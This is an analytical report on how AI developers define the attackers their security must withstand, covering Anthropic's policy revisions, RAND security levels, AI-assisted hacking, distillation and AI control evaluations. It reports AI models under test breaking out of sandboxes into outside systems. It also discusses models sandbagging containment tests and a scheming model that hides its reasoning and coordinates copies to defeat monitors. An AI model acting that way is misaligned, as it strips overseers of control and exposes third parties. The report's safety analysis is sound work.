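The reasoning is that a rival bound by the same safety rules would do less harm with a stolen model. If every leading state and company joined, the remaining attackers might be criminals and smaller states, and SL4 could be more security than anyone needed. The passage would also settle the argument over cloud providers. Google develops advanced models of its own, so under a credible regime Anthropic would no longer have to plan for theft by Google's staff, even though version 2.2 had listed corporate espionage teams as attackers in scope. Anthropic does not define "credible", and a state that signed an agreement and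 then broke it would be a much more dangerous attacker than one everybody already distrusted.

### When the stronger commitments apply

The old policy always allowed some exceptions. Williams and Freund trace this "escape clause" through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would also invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

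Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy started from strong protection, which the company could lower if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 starts from the company's present protection and requires it to raise that protection only in certain circumstances. The two arrangements would lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing. But companies keep their security secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge which circumstances apply. Uncertainty about rivals therefore now leaves the weaker requirement in place instead of the stronger one.

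In an appendix, Anthropic lists three circumstances in which it has additional obligations. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment to get one.
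- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
- If a single competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither commitment to delay applies when several companies are roughly level and at least one of them is careless. Yet Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for the rewrite, and thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The second commitment also refers to a competitor's overall reduction of risk, so Anthropic could in principle have weaker weight security than its rivals and make up for it elsewhere.

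Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. In April 2026 it added a sentence to version 3.1 saying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This only clarified the policy, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented Anthropic from pausing.

### Could Anthropic have kept the earlier promises?

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, which makes it a collective action problem. In its view, if one company stopped development to build better defences while others continued without them, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

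This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a careless rival's model could already help people make weapons, Anthropic's security would do little to protect the public, because a thief would steal the rival's model instead. But the argument assumes the rival's model is about as good as Anthropic's. If Anthropic was ahead, a state that wanted the best model would still gain by stealing Anthropic's, which is presumably why Anthropic kept a stricter commitment for that case.

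Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had passed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. This timing fits the view that the threshold no longer worked. It also fits the view that Anthropic removed an obligation just as it was about to become binding, the kind of change Greenblatt had complained about in 2025. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

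Some critics who doubt the old promises accept their removal. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but they still reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first. They became more favourable after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option they prefer.

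The claim that the old weight-security promise was impossible to keep needs more support than it has received. Karnofsky's point about SL5 agrees with RAND's view in 2024. But the promise that became a recommendation corresponded to SL4, which RAND considered costly and disruptive but did not rule out. Anthropic may well have found SL4 too expensive to reach alone before its models crossed the relevant thresholds. That argument is about cost and competition, and an estimate of either would make it more convincing.

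Williams and Freund write that many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own policies without adding anything in exchange. Anthropic made its promises depend on rivals, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in their policies of early 2025. Stelling and colleagues had warned before version 3.0 appeared that if each company measures its risk against its competitors, standards can fall together without any single company appearing to lower them.

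In exchange, Anthropic offered risk reports published every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. If that principle had applied to the policy itself in May 2025, it would have directly addressed the suspicion about the insider footnote.

### When a threshold moves

A company can also change its assumed adversary without rewriting its description of the attacker. If its strongest security applies only to models above a certain capability level, redefining that level changes when the security applies. Anthropic has revised two such definitions since February 2026.

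Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It was unclear whether this meant twice as much progress in what AI can do or twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic specified the first in version 3.1. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because computing power can limit what they get done. The clarified threshold is harder to reach than one based on productivity.

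In version 3.4, Anthropic went further and decided that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 to 3, but AI systems doing research keep it at 9. AI has then more than doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is no particular sign of that. Whatever the trend, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

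The distinction matters less to a thief. A model that doubles the pace of research would be just as valuable to a foreign laboratory in a year when chips were scarce. A definition suited to the danger of self-improvement can therefore delay a developer's planning for state attackers. In Anthropic's case, it also delays the commitments that apply only to "highly capable" models.

The threshold for new weapons has become lower in one respect and higher in another. In version 3.0 it covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the harm had to be potentially far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of May 2026, harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists and take a well-resourced team through the whole process of design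 and deployment. Whether a given model reaches the threshold sooner or later as a result depends on whether the harm requirement or the capability requirement is harder for it to meet.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 links any level of weight security to a model's skill at cyber attacks. Earlier versions had listed that skill only as a subject under assessment. In June 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules to governments that would require every large developer to test for and report on four risks, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, which may well cover the subject.

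Another criticism, made by Williams and Freund in March, was that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's June proposal would require large developers to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders in proportion to the consequences of a theft, test those defences regularly and report distillation attacks. Anthropic mentions "sophisticated state actors" as a reason for this. But the proposal is less specific about what companies should withstand than Anthropic's recommendations to the industry. It doesn't ask governments to require SL4 or any other level, or to make companies name the attackers they can withstand.

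### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's recent changes have dealt more with the model as an adversary than with thieves. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

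OpenAI had assumed too weak an adversary. It had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, so it had not been monitoring that model. It has since made its rules stricter and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. According to Constantin, this monitoring checks every token a model processes, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and uses about 20 per cent more computing. Because the requirement depends on a model's general ability, OpenAI does not have to predict which models will misbehave.

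In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Defining the adversary as "our strongest current model" has an advantage over a written description, because the adversary becomes more capable whenever the company's models do. However, a model could hold back during the tests to keep the containment from improving. None of these changes specifies which human thieves OpenAI expects to stop from taking Astra's weights, although a thief who succeeded would have a model that is very capable at hacking.

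Google DeepMind's framework became more specific and in some ways stricter. The first version, published in May 2024, described increasing levels of security but did not specify which dangerous abilities called for which level. The February 2025 version did, so outsiders could for the first time work out which attackers Google DeepMind thought it should be able to stop for a given model. That version also presented the levels as recommendations for the field and allowed the company's own adoption to depend on others, an arrangement Anthropic reached a year later. In September 2025, a third version extended the company's safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This matters for theft as well as misbehaviour, because a company's most valuable weights are often those of a model it has not yet released.

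## How attackers have changed since the levels were written

A written description of an assumed adversary goes out of date if real attackers become more capable and nobody updates it. A company can then keep every promise it made and still be easier to steal from than before. Outsiders are less likely to notice this than a rewritten policy, because there is no new version to compare with the old one.

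RAND's definitions of the five attacker classes have stayed the same since 2024, but what an attacker can do with the same people, money and time has changed a great deal, mainly because of AI. Nevo and colleagues expected some of this, and marked several of their 2024 feasibility scores as likely to change very rapidly.

### What better attackers do to a security level

RAND introduces a protective measure at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1, so a rise in the weaker classes' scores moves measures down the scale. Suppose that AI helps every class with an invented attack vector:

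| Invented vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | SL4 |
| Scores after attackers improve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |

RAND's 2024 list for SL3 includes no measure aimed at this vector, although under RAND's rule such a measure now belongs at SL2. A company that completed the list may therefore no longer meet the definition of SL3, which is that it can probably stop OC3 attackers.

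It is also unclear how to classify an attacker who uses AI. If an amateur with several days and $1,000 can use an AI model to do the work of ten professionals, the operation could count as OC1 by the attacker's resources or OC3 by the attacker's capability. If it counts as OC1, the OC1 scores have to rise. If it counts as OC3, the scores can stay the same, but far more people can now mount an OC3 operation, and RAND's classes do not specify how many operations a company should expect. A company that claims to stop OC3 therefore needs to say whether it classifies attackers by resources or capability, and to date its estimate.

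### Individuals who work like teams

Some of the best evidence on what attackers can now do comes from the companies whose models they use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. A hacktivist, several people out for money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits.

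Anthropic suspects that several of the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. The criminals went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company, and at another victim they turned one stolen credential into full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. RAND's definition of OC3 allows several months for an operation. If the same class of attacker can finish within hours, defenders have much less time to notice and respond, even though the attacker still fits the definition.

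The same criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. That is as large as the hypothetical model used earlier to illustrate limits on outgoing data, so criminals can already move a file of that size out of a company without such a limit.

States have also benefited from AI. An operator that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to replace its tools once security products recognised them. Defenders have long relied on detection to make attacks require more effort, and Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, recover faster than defenders can develop new detections.

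Criminals and amateurs have narrowed the gap with states in labour and tools. RAND's state attackers also have legal cover, intercepted communications, access built up over decades and the ability to place their own people in jobs, and an AI model does not obviously provide any of these. For criminals and amateurs, the scores for breaking in over a network are therefore the most likely to have risen. Their scores for bribery, physical entry and tampering with equipment may have changed much less.

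Anthropic also found that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A company that defines its adversary by type might therefore be unable to tell, after a theft, whether the thief was one it had promised to stop. Until February 2026, for example, Anthropic's own policy covered criminal groups but excluded states that specifically targeted the company.

The report is limited evidence about the theft of model weights. In the cases above, the attackers took customer records, mailboxes and similar data from ordinary companies and public bodies, which are easier targets than a leading AI developer should be. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also sees only how people use its own models. On the other hand, it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families, so the attackers did all this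 with weaker models.

An earlier campaign shows that an attacker can succeed even when most of its attempts fail. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 high-value targets and, according to Just Security, achieved "a handful of successful intrusions". If a handful means five, the success rate was about 17 per cent. RAND would give an attack with those odds its lowest score, but the group still got into several valuable organisations because AI made it easy to try so many.

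### The UK's hardest test network

Unlike threat reports, government tests can measure how far a model gets without any human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

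The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the median cost, RAND's amateur could pay for five runs with $1,000, and an OC2 attacker could pay for 59 with $10,000.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate against this network were 78 per cent and the runs were independent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The true rate is therefore probably higher than that, close to or within RAND's top band of more than 80 per cent. But this is the rate for one network under particular conditions, and most of those conditions favoured the attacker:

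| Condition of the test | How a real theft of weights would differ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | An ordinary customer would face them. Someone who had stolen the weights could avoid many of them |
| No security staff were defending the network | A real company's staff might notice the attack and stop it |
| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | A real attacker would have to obtain that access first |
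| The network had strong controls and no deliberately planted way in | Little: this makes the test more realistic than earlier ones |
| The aim was to compromise the network | A thief must also get a very large file out |

The test is good evidence that a model can get through a well-protected network on its own for the price of a cheap flight. It does not show how likely a model is to steal weights from a company with alert staff, isolated storage and a cap on outgoing data. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless considers the result serious enough that organisations should reassess their resilience now.

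These models still fail the hardest tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, against 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, against 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". If the Elite challenges resemble what a top-priority state operation can do, the strongest human teams still have abilities that attackers cannot yet get from a model.

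Industry and government accounts give different impressions of how sudden the change has been. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend. In early 2025, forecasters predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. At the start of 2026, most leading models scored around 80 per cent, and Mythos later reached 93 per cent. In the UK test, however, the success rate rose from zero for one model to 100 per cent for its successors.

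Both can be true, because a break-in takes many steps. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps and the attacker cannot retry a failed one. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time finishes about 1 per cent of its attacks (0.8²⁰), while one that completes each step 98 per cent of the time finishes 67 per cent. Steady progress on single steps can therefore take models from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within one or two releases. A company that waits for attacks to succeed before it updates its assumed adversary may get very little warning. But if the trend is as regular as the Forum believes, the company could write down today the attacker it expects in a year.

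### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI may also have weakened cryptography, which defenders use at every security level. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* explained that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

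Outsiders cannot tell from this whether weights are now easier to steal. RAND requires companies to encrypt weights from SL1 upwards, but stored files and network connections typically use different encryption algorithms. The companies have not said which kind is affected. The SL5 Standard's rule on using encryption devices from different suppliers protects a link against a flaw in one supplier's product, but not against a flaw in an algorithm that both products use.

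The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A state that recorded a company's encrypted weights as they travelled between data centres could be holding a copy that it cannot yet read. By the time the state could decrypt the copy, the model might be commercially worthless, since AI models age quickly, but any help it could give with weapons would last longer. A company that uses encryption to keep weights from a state therefore has to decide how many years the encryption must hold.

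The discoveries also give thieves a new reason to steal models. The strongest attackers RAND describes have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and two private companies have now obtained some knowledge of that kind from their models. Someone who stole one of those models might be able to repeat the discoveries.

### Copying a model without taking its weights

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training its own model on the first one's outputs. Companies call this distillation and often do it legitimately with their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American developers' models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation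 Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies regard distillation as the core of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

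Isolated storage and guarded buildings do nothing to stop distillation, because the attacker needs only what any customer has, the ability to ask the model questions, and a company that sells access has to answer them. Weight theft can be assessed by how likely each attempt is to succeed, since the thief either gets the file or does not. In distillation, almost every request succeeds and the harm grows with the total, so a company that wants to include it in its adversary statement would have to define failure as an amount, such as how much a rival can extract before the company notices. Consistent with this, the agencies recommend that companies look for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share what they learn with each other.

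The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they do not say it directed them. The attackers therefore fall between corporate espionage and state operations, and Anthropic's 2025 policy put one of those categories in scope and the other out of scope.

The advisory contains little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details cannot be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of distilled models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The main accusation does not depend on these details. Anthropic separately reports one case of illicit distillation that involved its most capable class of models.

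Distillation also yields less than stealing the weights. The distiller gets an imitation of only some of the model's abilities, and still needs its own computing power and engineers to train a model on the data. Widespread distillation is therefore not evidence that weights are easy to steal. It may even suggest that they are hard to steal, since a company that had the weights would have less need to send the model millions of questions.

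For companies that do rely on limiting outgoing data, some research suggests that the size of the weights protects them less than was assumed.

### How well the leading companies are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in an account of that report, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

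Faisal adds that the newspaper got its information on the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating. Outside assessors can miss defences that a company keeps secret, but they can also miss weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower.

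"Just below level 3" can also describe very different companies, since a company can miss SL3 because it can't stop crime syndicates or because it can't stop insiders. Anthropic did not promise in its 2025 policy to stop insiders with access to the weights, which suggests that its gap might be there. But it is unclear from the published accounts what either company lacks, or whether the assessors compared the companies with RAND's 2024 list of measures or with what OC3 attackers can do today.

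There is less doubt about states. In its August risk report, as Faisal relates, Anthropic described its own security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of attacks. It added that no leading developer meets that standard. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so this is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, which agree with it.

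Other observers have reached similar or harsher conclusions. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies at roughly SL3. Participants in an expert discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in January thought that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that by early April the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It gives three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using autonomous agents on a scale that its monitoring was not built for, and it was adding new infrastructure very quickly. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Most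 teams had met their targets by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights. If it also limited who can request access, it shrank the group of employees whom its 2025 policy had not promised to stop. It gives no figures, so outsiders still do not know how large that group is. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief or a model to get data out.

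Reaching the levels meant for states would require more from the companies. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, strengthen control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies could do much more on their own and that the government should require it.

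### Who broke in during 2026

The incidents reported in 2026 involved several kinds of attacker, few of whom resemble the thieves in company policies.

| Reported | Attacker | Target | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Unauthorised users, through a contractor's access | Anthropic | Reached the Mythos Preview model |
| July | OpenAI's own models, during testing | Hugging Face | Broke into its systems |
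| July | Claude models, during testing | Three outside organisations | Gained access to real computer systems |
| August | Claude Mythos 5, during a UK government test | Systems on the live internet | Took a series of unauthorised actions |
| September | Three researchers at a small Indian firm, using Claude | OpenAI | Broke into its systems |
| October | A group aligned with China | AI policy experts | Impersonated insiders to steal logins |

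*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the April incident, which happened on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The users got in through access that Anthropic had given to an outside company, so the dispute over whether a partner's staff count as insiders applies to a real case. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than copying its weights, however, because the developer can cut off the users once it finds them.

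The September breach is the closest to the attacks that RAND had in mind. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies the firm as Hacktron. A team of three is larger than an OC2 operation but much smaller than the ten people in OC3, so the breach fits the idea that AI lets small teams do more. But the three were professionals, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws for a company to fix. Participants can work without fear of prison, which RAND's scores treat as a real obstacle for attackers. The breach shows that a small group could get into OpenAI, but not how much further it would have had to go to reach the weights.

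In three of the six incidents, the attacker was an AI model under test. *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its three cases days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, but Anthropic says its models did not need to break out because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The UK testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

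These incidents matter for weight security because a model that can get out of a sealed environment and into another company's systems might do the same inside its developer's network. However, no model in them was trying to steal weights, and the victims were not the models' developers. Anthropic now plans for this, and lists two risks besides ordinary theft that it says have become more acute: its own models hacking out of its systems, and outsiders using its models or other companies' models to hack in. The Hacktron team used AI to hack into OpenAI in this second way.

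Only the last incident involves a suspected state. The security company Proofpoint says the hackers posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee (Stan 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The group wanted the logins of people who advise on AI policy, which might be useful for espionage but would not normally give an attacker access to the weights.

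None of these accounts describes a theft of weights. This is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen any, because they tend to sell, leak or demand money for what they steal, and the theft would probably have become known. It is much weaker evidence about states, whose most serious operations seldom become public, as RAND's experts warned. A state that had copied a leading model would have reason to keep quiet and go on using it, unlike the developers and friendly hackers in the table, who had reasons to disclose what happened.

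## The adversary assumed in an AI control evaluation

A company securing its model weights has to guess what outside attackers can do. In a control evaluation, the assumed adversary is the company's own model, which runs on the company's servers and which staff can copy, train and test as often as they like. But staff can't simply trust its test results, because a hostile model would have reason to hide its abilities. Control evaluations therefore assume the model has some abilities and measure the rest.

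Some developers now plan openly for such an adversary. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) published an "AI Control Roadmap" that treats the AI agents working inside the company as potentially misaligned. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent could try to evade oversight, copy out a model, start an unauthorised deployment or otherwise undermine safety. Besides these aims, evaluators have to specify how well the agent plans, what it knows and how many chances it gets.

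Experience with human insiders only partly helps to specify the adversary in a control evaluation. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, said in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026) that the company borrows a lot from defences against malicious employees, but that "AI is systematically different from humans". One difference is that agents might act much faster and on a larger scale than a single rogue employee. Intent also differs. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which is about models used in government agencies, quotes a definition of insider risk that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", whereas the adversary in a control evaluation always acts wittingly.

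### What Redwood assumes about the model

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has listed seven assumptions behind much of his control research. In general terms, they are:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Aim | The model consistently tries to defeat the safety measures |
| Planning | It is very good at working out how, and leaves no readable trace of its reasoning |
| Coordination | All its copies follow a single plan |
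| Shared signals | The copies can settle on the same signal without agreeing on it beforehand |
| Precision | It can keep to a plan that calls for misbehaving rarely and at an exact rate |
| Knowledge of the defences | It knows exactly which safety measures the developer uses |
| Knowledge of the work | It knows a lot about the kinds of task it will receive |

Redwood assumes that the model can work out its plan in its internal calculations without writing it down. This assumption matters because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it.

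A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. Redwood assumes that these copies coordinate as one attacker who can be in many places, although thousands of employees could hardly keep a conspiracy secret. The number of attempts depends on how much work the company gives the model. A model that misbehaved on 0.01 per cent of its tasks would make about 100 attempts in a million tasks.

The model is assumed to know the safety measures exactly, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but to know only in general what its tasks are like.

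Shlegeris considers each assumption plausible but thinks the first dangerous models may not fit all seven. The list describes the adversary the defence should withstand, not how any existing model behaves.

### Assumed plans, measured actions

Shlegeris does not assume that the model is arbitrarily good at carrying out its plans, though people who write about superintelligence often do. Under that assumption, a control evaluation would have little to measure, because some harmful outputs will get past almost any set of safety measures, and a perfect adversary would produce one whenever it wanted. In its backdoor experiment, Redwood therefore counted how often the model managed to produce such an output.

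The assumed adversary is therefore an excellent strategist with only the practical skill of the model under test. Redwood's affordances follow the same division:

| Stage | Who does the work | What they have | Ability concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The red team | Time, knowledge of the measures and the kinds of task, and chances to practise | Planning, which Redwood assumes |
| Test | The model alone | What it learned in preparation, and the task in front of it | Action, which Redwood measures |

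A red team that saw the exact test cases could write the harmful outputs itself, and the result would not show whether the model can produce them. The red team is like a coach preparing a pupil for a school exam. The coach may know the syllabus and the past papers and drill the pupil for months, but the pupil sits the exam alone. If the coach had seen the questions in advance, they could have dictated the answers, and the mark would not measure what the pupil can do.

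Measuring action is still difficult, because a model might perform badly on purpose and lead the developer to underestimate it. Redwood's remedy is to train the model to do the task, using cases in which the evaluators can recognise good performance. But training can also teach the model new abilities, which would lead the developer to overestimate it. To limit this error, evaluators need tasks varied enough that the model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns, and they have to keep the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Planning is harder to test this way, because defeating a safety measure may take only a few insights. If the model learns them in training, the test can't show whether it could have found them on its own.

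Redwood has occasionally tested planning as well. *Subversion Strategy Eval* measured how well models could work out a strategy for themselves. Shlegeris regrets that Redwood used the word "control" both for the general goal of limiting the harm a hostile model could do and for tests that make all of these assumptions. He proposed calling the tests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations". A company that reports only a "control evaluation" may have assumed a much weaker planner.

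An experiment can't include a perfect planner, so the red team has to supply the plan. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) formally require the red team to be better than the model at subverting the safety measures. If it isn't, its failure is weak evidence that the model would fail too. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team meets this requirement, and are unsure whether any red team could meet it for a sufficiently capable model.

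In 2024 they nevertheless thought that the condition might hold, mainly because the red team has advantages over the model. It can learn from failed attempts, whereas a developer would probably catch a deployed model that failed. It may have read security documents that the model has never seen. It can use tools the model lacks, such as a search engine, and get help from weaker AI models that the developer trusts. If a model knew the safety measures exactly, as Redwood assumes, the red team's advantage in knowledge would mostly disappear. Models have also become much better attackers since 2024, as the UK's network tests showed, so a developer would have to make this judgement again for every new model.

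### Google DeepMind's version: misuse testing with a new attacker

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents control evaluations as an extension of the tests developers already run against misuse. In a misuse test, the red team plays a malicious customer who tries to get dangerous help from the model. In a control evaluation, the attacker is the model itself, acting from inside the system. The red team instructs or further trains it to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage, and the evaluators record how often it succeeds.

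In misuse tests, Shah and his co-authors give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weaker safeguards to beat, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the red team. In misalignment tests, they also allow unrealistic advantages, so that the red team's attacks are stronger than any the developer expects to meet.

The same affordance can therefore have two justifications. A red team might be given full knowledge of the safeguards because the real attacker would have it too, or to make up for having two weeks for a job on which the real attacker could spend two years. An outsider needs to know which reason applies. Evaluators could reasonably withhold the knowledge from a red team that had two years if it was only meant to make up for the shorter time, but withholding it would make the test too easy to pass if the real attacker would have it.

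Shah and colleagues also specify how capable a model they assume, which Redwood's list does not. They consider an AI system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. They believe they can defer those risks because they expect abilities to grow without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, but they do not assume this growth will be slow in calendar time. A developer that follows their reasoning should update its assumed adversary whenever its models become substantially more capable, which might be several times a year.

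Their definition sets a minimum but no maximum, since "matches or exceeds" the 99th percentile also covers systems far above it. RAND's classes have upper limits, so a company that claims to withstand OC3 has already specified the strongest attacker its claim covers. A company that claims to control "99th percentile" models would have to add how much stronger a model its safety measures could handle.

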